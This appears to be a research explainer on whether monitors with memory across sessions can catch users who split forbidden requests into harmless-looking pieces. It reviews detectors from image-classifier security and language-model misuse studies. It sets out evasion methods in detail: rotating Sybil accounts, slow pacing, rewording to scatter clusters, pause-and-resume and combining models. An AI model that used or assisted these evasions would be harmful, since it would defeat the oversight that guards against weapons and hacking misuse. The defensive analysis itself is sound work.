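# Can monitoring across sessions catch users who split harmful requests apart?

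## Why a check on one message misses a split request

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, forbid uses such as getting help to build weapons or break into other people's computers. They train the model to refuse such requests, and they run separate programs, usually called monitors, that read requests and answers and block what looks harmful. Most monitors judge one message or one conversation at a time, so a user can divide a forbidden task into smaller requests that each look permissible, send them separately and combine the answers. This is a split request, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Providers have found real campaigns that used this method.

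The obvious remedy is a monitor with a memory, which checks each new request together with earlier ones. Researchers first built such monitors to protect image classifiers and have more recently adapted the idea to language models. The memory's role is easiest to see in an example with no content.

Suppose a forbidden task needs three answers, A, B and C, each of which ordinary users request every day for other purposes. In one case, a single person asks for A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, in three separate conversations, and combines the answers to complete the task. In another, three strangers who never meet send the same requests on the same days, and nobody completes the task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on a similar pair of cases. The text of request B is the same in both, so a check that uses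 only that text has to return the same verdict. Allowing B gives the attacker one of the three answers, while blocking it also denies the answer to a stranger with an ordinary reason to ask.

A larger model or more training data usually helps when a filter fails, but neither helps here. A classifier of single requests bases its verdict only on the text, and the text doesn't show which other answers B will be combined with or who will have them, which is what decides whether B is harmful. Blocking requests at random doesn't solve this either. A check that blocks a random half of all requests for B stops half of the attacks (fewer, if attackers try again) and turns away half of B's innocent users. The attack fails if any one of the three answers is missing, so the provider can turn away the fewest innocent users by blocking the answer that has the fewest, but it can't avoid turning some away.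 Sun and colleagues call an innocent request for the same capability that an attacker seeks a matched control. Matched controls are the hard cases for every monitor, because working out what a request is good for doesn't separate them from the attack.

A stateless safety check judges the current request or conversation with no memory of others. A stateful monitor also uses stored information about earlier requests. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools). Each session has its own context, the text that the model has in view, and a new session normally starts with none of the old text. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that the attacker remembers earlier conversations even though the agent does not.

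The provider sees accounts, but it would like to see actors, the people or groups who receive and combine the answers. One actor can hold twenty accounts, and an office can share one account among people who never combine their answers. Linkage is evidence that different sessions or accounts belong to the same actor, such as similar requests, matching hours of use or a common network route. This evidence is usually suggestive but seldom conclusive.

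Sybil accounts are accounts that one actor controls in order to look like many users. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about networks of computers that have to rely on strangers. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different party, one party can always pass for several, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets. Requiring newcomers to do resource-intensive work doesn't prevent this unless everyone does the work at the same moment, because one party can otherwise finish it for one identity and then reuse the same resources for the next. A model provider is better placed than the computers in such a network because it can act as the authority and require proof of identity, though with some loss of access and privacy.

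### Where the idea comes from

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains permitted pieces in separate contexts and combines them into a forbidden whole. A filter that checks one piece has no access to the others. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole, in which several robots bound never to harm a human each perform an innocent-looking step of a poisoning. It also notes that the user must already know how the pieces fit together, a limit that later writing tends to overlook. Many conceivable splits are therefore useless, since anyone able to assemble a secret letter by letter must already know it.

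A year later some of the same researchers turned the observation into something measurable. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" tries to force one forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training forbids. It succeeds or fails on that output. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, and any number of permitted answers may each bring it a little closer. To measure the second kind they let a weaker model, working for the attacker, question a stronger one and then take a multiple-choice test. If the weaker model gave the right option probability p₀ before the questioning and p₁ after it, the leakage is

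p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The ratio measures how much the attacker's belief changed, and the factor in front gives less weight to changes that leave the attacker still ignorant. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts a hundred times as much.

Suppose a filter caps the expected leakage of each answer at some small ε. The attacker can put every question in a fresh context, so the filter cannot rely on the history. Glukhov and colleagues show that k answers may then leak up to k times ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another, which vanishes under some assumptions. To keep the total under a fixed ceiling, a filter without memory must therefore set ε low enough for k answers, even for a user who asks only one question. One filter that achieves the cap returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. Honest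 users whose requests go through it get a fraction t of the usefulness they would have had, and t shrinks as the cap tightens. The researchers prove that any filter with this kind of guarantee causes some such loss. That is a fair argument for memory, since a provider that could tell a user's first question from their fortieth would not have to restrict both equally.

Glukhov and colleagues draw on a precedent for this reasoning in privacy research. Data holders once deleted names from datasets to make them anonymous, but a combination of harmless attributes could still single a person out. The field moved to differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit what any one person's record can reveal.

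*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024; presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025) shows that a user can also split a task between two models. Many forbidden tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but harmful one. The user takes the hard part to a capable, well-guarded model and the easy part to a weak one that refuses little. In one of the paper's tests, such a pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while the weak model alone managed about 3% at best and the capable one alone never succeeded. The guarded model never produces anything harmful, so even perfect refusal training would not prevent this. The provider's logs may also contain only some of the pieces, and the missing one is likely to be the one that would have looked worst.

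Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that defenders need state to detect this sort of misuse. Their stateful defense keeps a buffer of one user's past queries and answers, under a stable account, and blocks the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They acknowledge that an attacker may rotate accounts, so tying the buffer to a stable account is one of several design decisions.

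### Five choices behind every stateful monitor

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by its view (the part of the record it reads), its cadence (the points at which it gives a score) and its scoring rule, and they list whether it keeps state as a further design choice. For a monitor that works across sessions, that last item needs unpacking. Whoever builds one has to settle five questions:

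1. Whose requests go into one pool?
2. How long do they stay there?
3. How does the monitor relate one request to another?
4. What triggers an alarm?
5. What happens next?

Two designs from 2026 link requests in quite different ways. Isak and Dressman pool sessions by user ID and keep their records permanently. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs, and the monitor records which of these a user's sessions have produced. When one user has a set fraction of the components for any listed attack, the monitor raises a flag stating which attack it is and how many components the user has. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) pool requests from all accounts. They convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together, and group nearby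 requests into clusters. When a cluster has gathered enough suspicious material, or a new request looks suspicious by itself, a second language model reads the related requests together and allows or refuses the new one.

Three of the five choices each have a well-known difficulty. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and changes behavior in response, will target whichever choice is weakest.

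If a monitor pools requests by account, an attacker with many accounts (Sybil accounts) can leave only one harmless piece in each pool. Isak and Dressman explicitly assume an attacker who does not spread activity across accounts. Pooling requests from all users removes the need for that assumption, but the attacker's few requests are then mixed with those of a vast number of other users. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage over a stateless check narrowed as innocent traffic grew.

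Long gaps between requests make retention difficult. Security specialists use the term "low and slow" for an intruder who does so little at a time, over so long, that no short window contains enough to notice. A monitor that deletes requests after a week will have lost A if an actor waits two weeks to ask for B. Keeping everything has drawbacks beyond storage and privacy. In the tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, ambiguous requests that stayed too long in a cluster's memory increased the number of false alarms. A permanent list of components has a related weakness, at least in principle, because it can only grow, and a busy innocent customer may have many components ticked off after three years.

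A monitor that looks for similar requests assumes that the parts of one attack resemble one another, and rewording weakens any resemblance. People whom Brown, Bhargav and colleagues asked to attack their monitor could use rewording to scatter one attack over several neighboring clusters and delay the review. The researchers responded by letting a request belong to more than one cluster. The assumption is doubtful even without rewording, because A, B and C are different requests by construction and may not lie close together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues assume that the parts still share some faint trace of the goal. Isak and Dressman avoid this assumption by looking at what the answers provide, but their approach covers only attacks whose components someone has listed in advance.

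### Counting catches and false alarms

Four metrics measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of attacks that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal despite the defense.

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured over requests, conversations or users. If a monitor flags 1% of innocent conversations and its errors are independent, a user with fifty innocent conversations has roughly a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. The monitor's false-positive rate could therefore be accurately reported as 1% of conversations or roughly 40% of such users.

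Recall and the attack success rate also may not add up to 100%, because a flag can come too late. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely only if it comes after an agent's first harmful step and before the agent completes the goal. The best of the 17 monitor configurations they tested distinguished split requests from innocent transcripts well, but all 17 did poorly at placing the first flag in that interval.

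Precision causes the most trouble in practice. A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are splitting requests. Its monitor has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 85 of the 100 along with 9,999 innocent users, so its precision is about 0.8%.

In general, if a fraction π of users are attackers, r is the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

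Raising the recall to a perfect 100% lifts the precision in the example only to about 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more, as the same invented service shows with recall held at 85%:

| False-positive rate (innocent users) | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 46% |
| 0.0085% | about 85 | 50% |

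For half the flags to be correct, the monitor may wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in 11,800.

Statisticians call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy, and it was a problem in computer security long before it was one for language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation whose computers write a million log records a day, about twenty of them left by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches all twenty can flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and expected that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon learn to ignore all alarms.

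Research on language models has begun to account for how rare attacks are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, reports precision assuming that 8% of cases are bad. That is 800 times the share of attackers in the invented service above, yet none of the models tested combined a precision of at least 70% with a miss rate of at most 25%. Pramod and colleagues drop F1, a popular score that blends precision and recall, because its value depends on how many attacks the benchmark's makers put in. They instead report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% of innocent transcripts. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but it would be a hopeless setting for a live service if every flag led to a ban, as the first row of the table suggests.

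A flag need not lead to a ban, so the fifth design choice matters a great deal. In the invented example, the first monitor narrows a million users to about 10,000, and attackers are some 84 times as common in that group as before. Suppose a slower and more expensive check then examines only those users, with the same 85% recall and 1% false-positive rate. About 72 attackers and 100 innocent users remain, and precision rises to 42%. This arithmetic assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The first check is most likely to flag innocent users who really did ask for the same things as an attacker, and a second check of the same requests may well find them just as suspicious.

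## The 2019 detector that watched each account

Researchers built the first monitors with a memory to protect image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a query-similarity detector, meant to catch people while they are making pictures that fool such a program. The detector keeps a record of what each account has sent and raises an alarm when new pictures are too similar to earlier ones.

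An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Let x be the original picture, f(x) its label and d a measure of the distance between two pictures. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if

d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ε is so small that the picture still plainly shows the same thing. In most of the tests by Chen and colleagues, no color value could change by more than 5% of its range, and the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label, which the researchers had picked at random. Many earlier defenses examined one picture at a time, and most of them had turned out to have serious flaws.

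The difficulty of finding such a picture depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how to change each pixel to get the wrong label, without sending any queries. One who can only send pictures to a company's server and read the labels has to find those changes by trial and error. The classifier almost always labels a slightly changed picture of a truck "truck" again, so one query reveals almost nothing. The attacker has to send many slight variations of the current picture, use the labels to pick the most promising small change, and repeat the process from the new picture. NES, a well-known method, needs 4 × 50 = 200 queries at its default settings to choose a single small step. Another method, the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture that has the wrong label and gradually moves it toward the original, staying just on the wrong side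 of the boundary where the label changes.

Both methods produce long runs of nearly identical pictures, so Chen and colleagues looked for signs of the attacker's search instead of judging whether any one picture was malicious. Attacks that see only labels still need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, according to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

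### Fifty nearest neighbors

The detector works as follows:

1. It stores each account's recent queries, either for a fixed time or up to a fixed number.
2. A neural network, the similarity encoder, converts each picture into an embedding of 256 numbers.
3. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored queries from the same account whose embeddings lie closest to the new one, and averages those 50 distances.
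4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.
5. The service then clears the account's stored queries and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.

If E(x) is the embedding of the new picture and x₁ to x₅₀ are its nearest stored neighbors, the detector raises an alarm when

(1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖ < δ,

where δ is the threshold. Specialists call the left-hand side the k-nearest-neighbor distance, here with k = 50.

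The encoder is there because raw pixels are a poor guide to likeness. If someone shifts or brightens a picture slightly, the distance between the two versions in pixels can jump, although a person sees the same dog. Comparing pixels would also require the service to keep full copies of its users' pictures, which takes more storage and is worse for privacy. Chen and colleagues instead trained the encoder with a contrastive loss, a penalty that the network learns to make small. Each training example combines two pairs of pictures. One pair holds a picture and a mildly altered copy of it, with embeddings eᵢ and eₚ. The other holds two unrelated pictures, with embeddings eⱼ and eₙ. The loss is

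L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²).

The first term grows as the picture and its copy move apart, so training pulls them together. The second term penalizes unrelated pictures only when they are closer together than a margin m, which the researchers set to √10. Without the second term, the network could bring the loss to zero by giving every picture the same embedding.

The choice of k = 50 neighbors was a compromise. With more neighbors, the threshold can be higher for the same number of false alarms, and a higher threshold forces an attacker to spread the queries farther apart. But the detector can't raise an alarm until it has stored k queries, so a larger k lets every new account send more queries before it can be flagged. The increase in the threshold leveled off at around k = 50.

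Chen and colleagues set the threshold using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny color pictures in ten classes. They chose the value at which the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if these arrived in random order. A stricter threshold would have raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) later analyzed this trade-off formally in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, deriving upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of encoders.

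The 0.1% false-positive rate is per query, but a single false positive gets the whole account banned. If errors were independent, an innocent user who sent 1,000 pictures would have about a 63% chance of a ban. Google's image service at the time allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, which would produce nearly two false alarms a minute at this rate. Chen and colleagues note that some earlier detectors worked at a rate of about 5%, but concede that a real service might need a rate below 0.1%.

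The true figure could be higher or lower. The calibration compared each picture with a pool drawn from the whole training set, where close neighbors are easier to find than in one person's short history, so the rate for ordinary accounts could be lower. But real customers don't send random pictures, which could raise the rate. Lee and colleagues give the example of stills from a security camera, which are all alike and which a detector of this type may flag as an attack.

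### Counting accounts

Chen and colleagues first ran the two attacks unmodified. Each attack continued after every alarm, as if the attacker had opened a new account, until it produced its adversarial example. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms.

The detector has to store 50 queries before it can judge the next one, and it clears its memory after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm for every 51 queries. Dividing 325,200 by 51 gives about 6,376, and dividing 14,720 by 51 gives about 289, so both alarm counts match the maximum to within one. Nearly every account was flagged at the first query where the rule permits it. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which considers the same detector for a different attack on classifiers, also treats queries in groups of k + 1 because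 each group can produce at most one alarm.

Yet both attacks succeeded in 100% of attempts despite the detector's near-perfect recall, because an attacker with enough accounts always got the picture in the end. Chen and colleagues therefore chose a measure between recall and attack success rate, the number of alarms an attacker sets off before succeeding. They assume that attackers can open as many accounts as they like but that each one requires something, such as a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee. Every alarm uses up one account, so the measure is also the number of accounts needed to produce an adversarial example. In effect, the detector limits each account to about fifty queries, and someone who sends varied pictures should seldom notice the limit.

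The researchers also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need with a single account and advance knowledge of which query would trigger the alarm. They assumed the best attack they had found, which sets off 97 alarms. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for them to expire 97 times, which takes more than a year. If it stores the latest 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to buy enough harmless ones to push the old ones out each time, about 970,000 in all. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, that comes to roughly $1,500, compared with $20 if there were no detector. Storing 100 hours of embeddings for a user who never stops sending queries takes 5.5 gigabytes, which costs the defender at most 14 cents a month.

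### Attackers who knew the rule

An attack designed before the detector existed is an easy test, so Chen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Their adaptive attackers tried to make the queries look less alike while still learning what they needed from the labels.

Simple disguises did them little good. Against NES attacks that used them, the detector still raised an alarm about once every 51 queries, for a total of between 119 and 504 alarms per success. The disguises also made the labels less informative, so that at most 55% of the attempts succeeded and in one variant none did. More elaborate attacks did better:

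| Attack | Attempts that succeeded | Queries | Alarms (accounts used) | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, best disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, best disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Hybrid, fewer similar queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The last column shows how much the attackers raised the number of queries they could send per account. The best disguise almost tripled it, because the encoder no longer recognized all of their pictures as alike. Even so, a single adversarial example took about a hundred accounts. The hybrid attack, which had the easier goal of a likely wrong label instead of a random one, seems to need the fewest, at 82. But its number of queries didn't vary, so a failed attempt presumably uses about as many accounts as a successful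 one. With one success in seven, each adversarial example would take closer to 600 accounts.

The encoder accounted for most of the detector's resistance to good disguises. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with plain pixel distance, the best NES attack set off 12 alarms instead of 97. The encoder made no difference against the mildest disguises, because pixel distance was enough to catch them.

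### What the result depends on

The detector's security rests on three assumptions: new accounts are costly, the encoder stays secret, and the attacker needs many similar queries.

The accounts needed for such an attack can be cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports average prices for the text-message verification that a fake account usually needs. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying 97 accounts would cost about $25 at the American price, roughly what the attacker would pay for the queries, and about $480 at the Japanese price. These averages cover many kinds of online platforms, from social media to ride-hailing apps, and a bought verification doesn't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify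 fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another.

A service can ask for more than a phone number. According to Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*, the AI company Anthropic asks some users of its Claude models for a physical government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie. A hundred identity documents with matching faces are presumably much harder to get than a hundred phone numbers. Security therefore depends on both the number of accounts an attacker needs and the difficulty of getting each one, which the provider partly controls. Later detectors avoided the problem by comparing queries across all accounts.

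Keeping the encoder secret matters because an attacker who had it could privately check which queries it would treat as similar. The service never shows the embeddings, but each ban reveals a little about them. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits from each banned account, and expected that rebuilding the encoder this way would take thousands of accounts. Delaying bans can reduce the leak further. One schedule they propose gives the attacker at most 10% more queries, so the best attack would still need about 88 accounts, down from 97. They didn't test their estimates of the leak by running an attack that tried to learn the encoder from bans.

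The attacker needs many similar queries only under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues found an attack that succeeded against their detector when the service returned its confidence in each label as well as the label, because each answer then carries more information. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier, or a good enough substitute, can do the searching offline and send only the finished picture. The researchers suggest pairing the detector with a way of training the classifier to resist such pictures. In their test, this cut the success rate of the most effective offline attack from 74% to 14%, but it also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker who will accept any mistake hardly needs to search, because a classifier that is right 92% of the time mislabels about one ordinary picture in 13.

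### The same rule applied to split requests

The similarity assumption fails most clearly for split text requests, first because they involve so few queries. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues limited their attacks on language models to twelve calls to the guarded model per task, and splitting a task within that limit was often enough. A detector that has to store 50 queries before it judges one would never have made a judgment.

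The difference comes from how much information each answer contains. A label from a list of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, and no more than about one bit near the boundary between two labels, so the attacker has to send thousands of queries. A language model's reply to a well-chosen question may supply a whole missing step, so the task doesn't force the attacker into a long search that a detector could catch.

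If a provider lowered k to, say, five, it would also have to lower the threshold to keep false alarms constant, and the detector would then flag only requests that are very close together. The parts of a split request may be farther apart than that. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues plotted how a small language model, Llama-3-8B, represents various questions internally. Jailbreak prompts landed near the forbidden questions they came from, while the parts of split requests landed mostly among harmless questions, and the more parts there were, the more harmless they looked. The plot doesn't directly measure how far the parts are from one another, but it suggests that their nearest neighbors would often be innocent requests.

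Training the encoder better wouldn't solve this either. To catch an attacker who asks for A, B and C, the contrastive loss would have to treat A and B as a matching pair. The encoder would then also place A and B close together for every innocent user who asks for both.

Similarity between queries is also weaker evidence of an attack in text than in images. Few people other than owners of security cameras have an honest reason to send a classifier thousands of nearly identical pictures, but a programmer may well paste slightly different versions of the same error message into a chatbot repeatedly. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) makes the same point about innocent users, and adds that a defense for text has to compare meanings instead of wording. The 2019 rule would probably flag the programmer and miss the person splitting a harmful request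 if it were applied unchanged to a chatbot.

The detector's approach fits jailbreaks better, because someone who tries one wording after another until one works is searching much as NES does. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor for split attacks also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

Keeping the encoder secret is as feasible for text as for images, but it protects less, because an attacker whose requests already differ from each other has little need to know how the monitor measures similarity.

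The assumption that accounts are costly carries over, and Sun and colleagues list a cost for new identities among the things that could make a defense against split requests work. But the attacker needs far fewer accounts. If a monitor could link any two parts of an attack sent from the same account, an attacker with twelve parts would need twelve accounts. At the Cambridge prices, these cost about $3 in total with American phone numbers and $59 with Japanese ones. Each account would have to cost about eight times as much to match the cost of the 97 accounts needed for the best attack against the image classifier. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that opening and switching accounts may itself leave traces that a provider can detect, and that the identity checks banks already perform could one day help establish who is behind an account.

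## Blacklight: comparing queries across all accounts

The 2019 detector watches each account separately, so it protects a classifier only as long as attackers can't easily get new accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who can send millions of queries, holds many accounts and network addresses, and moves to a new account whenever the service bans the old one. Its detector, also called Blacklight, therefore ignores who sent a picture and compares it with recent pictures from all users.

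The Blacklight paper illustrates the weakness of the older approach with an attack that sent 328 queries through a series of accounts. The 2019 detector flagged six of the queries, and the attacker lost an account each time. The classifier answered the other 322, which were enough to produce an adversarial example. The detector can't flag anything from an account until the classifier has answered about fifty of its queries, and the attacker keeps those answers after a ban. An attacker who leaves each account before that point never sets off an alarm.

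The simplest remedy would be to run the 2019 detector as if all users shared one account, but that would be far too slow. Its checking time grows with the number of stored queries, and with a million stored, it took 12 seconds to check a tiny picture that the classifier labeled in 50 milliseconds. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel takes even longer, about 23 minutes for one larger picture against a million others. Websites already use faster programs to find copies of a picture, for instance in copyright disputes, but these recognize a picture even after heavy editing and so flag too many innocent ones. One that Li and colleagues tried flagged over 10% of innocent photographs from Flickr and 67% of innocent video frames.

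Pictures from an attack are much more alike than that. The researchers measured eight attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Consecutive queries in an attack were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen innocent pictures. A test that flags only near-copies could therefore still catch the attacks.

### How a fingerprint works

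Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint, a short list of numbers that two near-copies have mostly in common:

1. It rounds every color value coarsely. Values run from 0 to 255, and the default setting sorts them into bands 50 wide, so most tiny changes disappear. The classifier still receives the original picture.
2. It writes the picture out as one long row of values and cuts the row into overlapping pieces. Each piece is 20 or 50 values long, depending on the kind of picture, and starts one place after the last.
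3. It puts each piece through a one-way hash function, which turns it into a large number that looks random. The same piece always gives the same number, but nobody can work back from the number to the piece.
4. It keeps only the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with the stored ones. If any of them has more than 25 numbers in common with the new one, Blacklight flags the query.

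An image from CIFAR-10, the dataset Chen and colleagues used for the 2019 detector, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and yields 3,053 pieces.

The same steps work on an invented picture with only eight values. Suppose that the pieces are three values long, that the fingerprint keeps the three largest numbers, and that two matches are enough for an alarm. The store already holds a picture with the values 12, 61, 130, 180, 95, 33, 210 and 160. An attacker changes every value slightly and sends 15, 58, 133, 176, 97, 30, 214 and 148. Dividing by 50 and dropping the remainder turns the stored picture into 0 1 2 3 1 0 4 3 and the new one into 0 1 2 3 1 0 4 2. Only the last value has moved to a different band. With made-up hash numbers below 1,000, the pieces are:

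| Stored picture | Hash number | New picture | Hash number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 417 | 0 1 2 | 417 |
| 1 2 3 | 902 | 1 2 3 | 902 |
| 2 3 1 | 158 | 2 3 1 | 158 |
| 3 1 0 | 866 | 3 1 0 | 866 |
| 1 0 4 | 639 | 1 0 4 | 639 |
| 0 4 3 | 745 | 0 4 2 | 288 |

The stored fingerprint is 902, 866 and 745, and the new one is 902, 866 and 639. Two of the three numbers match, so Blacklight flags the query. An unrelated picture would have different pieces, so its numbers would probably match none of these.

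Keeping the largest numbers may look arbitrary, but it ensures that two similar pictures keep the same pieces. If Blacklight chose 50 of the 3,053 pieces at random for each picture, even two identical pictures would on average have fewer than one in common. An attacker can't predict which pieces will count, because that depends on all the hash numbers, and Blacklight mixes a secret random value, called a salt, into the hashing. Another salt shifts every color value before the rounding. If x is a color value and s its secret shift, the band is

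⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋,

so the attacker doesn't know where one band ends and the next begins.

For each hash number, the store lists the fingerprints that contain it, so Blacklight only has to look up 50 numbers and find which stored fingerprint comes up most often. The time this takes hardly depends on the size of the store. With a million fingerprints stored, the whole check took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

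An earlier version of the paper, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), includes a proof of how quickly the chance of a match falls as two pictures diverge. If D of their N pieces differ, the probability that Blacklight takes them for a match is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S.

Here S is the size of the fingerprint, T is the largest number of matches that doesn't cause an alarm, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula gives the chance that more than T of S randomly drawn pieces are unchanged. In experiments, the true rate stayed close to this limit. For a CIFAR-10 picture at the default settings, the limit is almost 100% when a quarter of the pieces differ and almost zero when three quarters do.

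### Rejecting queries instead of banning accounts

When Blacklight flags a query, the service refuses to answer it but takes no action against the account. Li and colleagues also considered bans and deliberately misleading answers. Misleading answers would take more computing, and a mistake could give the attacker real information. With bans, a false alarm would lock out a legitimate user, and they would do little to stop an attacker who has spare accounts.

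Rejecting a query harms an innocent user much less than banning the account. Under the 2019 detector, an innocent user with 1,000 pictures had about a 63% chance of a ban. With rejection at the same false-positive rate, that user would lose about one answer. Blacklight's own false-positive rate was below 0.1% of queries on the test pictures from all four collections the researchers used.

Rejection stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly all of the queries, because each answer that gets through helps the attacker a little. The researchers ran eight attacks against four classifiers, 1,000 times each (500 for ImageNet), and Blacklight detected every run. It caught seven of the eight attacks after an average of two to eight queries and rejected more than 96% of their queries. It took 18 to 42 queries to detect the eighth, the Boundary Attack, and rejected between 64% and 95% of its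 queries, depending on the classifier.

None of the eight attacks succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. The same attacks succeeded against the 2019 detector in 85% to 100% of attempts on CIFAR-10 when attackers switched accounts, exactly as often as with no defense. Blacklight's result is less impressive for attacks that were already weak, such as one that succeeded in only 1% of attempts on an undefended classifier of handwritten digits.

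The researchers also attacked Blacklight with full knowledge of its design. Their strongest attack succeeded in up to 25% of attempts when they switched off the secret shift of the color values, and in none when it was on. Blacklight did worse when attackers could alter the picture more visibly. It detected only 40% of the runs of each of two attacks when they could change the picture four times as much as usual. Lowering the alarm threshold from 25 matches to 15 raised the detection rate for one attack to 95% but left the other at 40%, and it increased the false-positive rate to 0.74% of queries.

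Pooling everyone's queries also creates false alarms that a per-account detector mostly avoids, because strangers can send the same picture. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before measuring false alarms, about 1,000 on average from the 80,000 Flickr photographs for each search word. Blacklight flagged an average of 0.37% of the remaining photographs, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". A real service would have to handle exact duplicates separately, perhaps by repeating the earlier answer, which would give an attacker no new information.

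Blacklight also flagged 1.74% of the frames from a collection of celebrity videos, which is surprisingly few for such similar pictures. Later tests produced much higher figures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Query Provenance Analysis* that Blacklight flagged 31.68% of frames from the same collection. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 series of successive security-camera stills with each of two classifiers, and it flagged all 100 series with one classifier and 96 with the other. The teams may have prepared their frames differently, but a service that receives video should probably expect figures closer to the higher ones.

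A small test suggests that the method also works on some text. Li, Shan and colleagues used it to protect a film-review classifier from attacks that change a few words at a time until it makes a mistake. Blacklight rejected at least 99.7% of the attack queries, starting with the second, and flagged 0.49% of innocent ones. But unlike split requests, these attacks send nearly the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

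### Waiting for the store to empty

A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes. Li, Shan and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook, so a service of that size would add about 600 gigabytes daily. The researchers assume that any real service has limited storage and must empty it periodically, for example every day or two.

A larger store probably also causes more false alarms, because each innocent picture has more chances to match something. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of the pictures in test collections of 10,000 to 50,000. When the researchers sent it a million ImageNet photographs without emptying the store, it flagged 0.37%. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison is rough.

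Emptying the store helps a patient attacker, who can stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. The researchers call this "pause and resume" and measured how long it would take. If an attack needs n queries, gets a answers in each cycle before a rejection, and has to wait a time R between resets, it lasts roughly

(n / a) × R.

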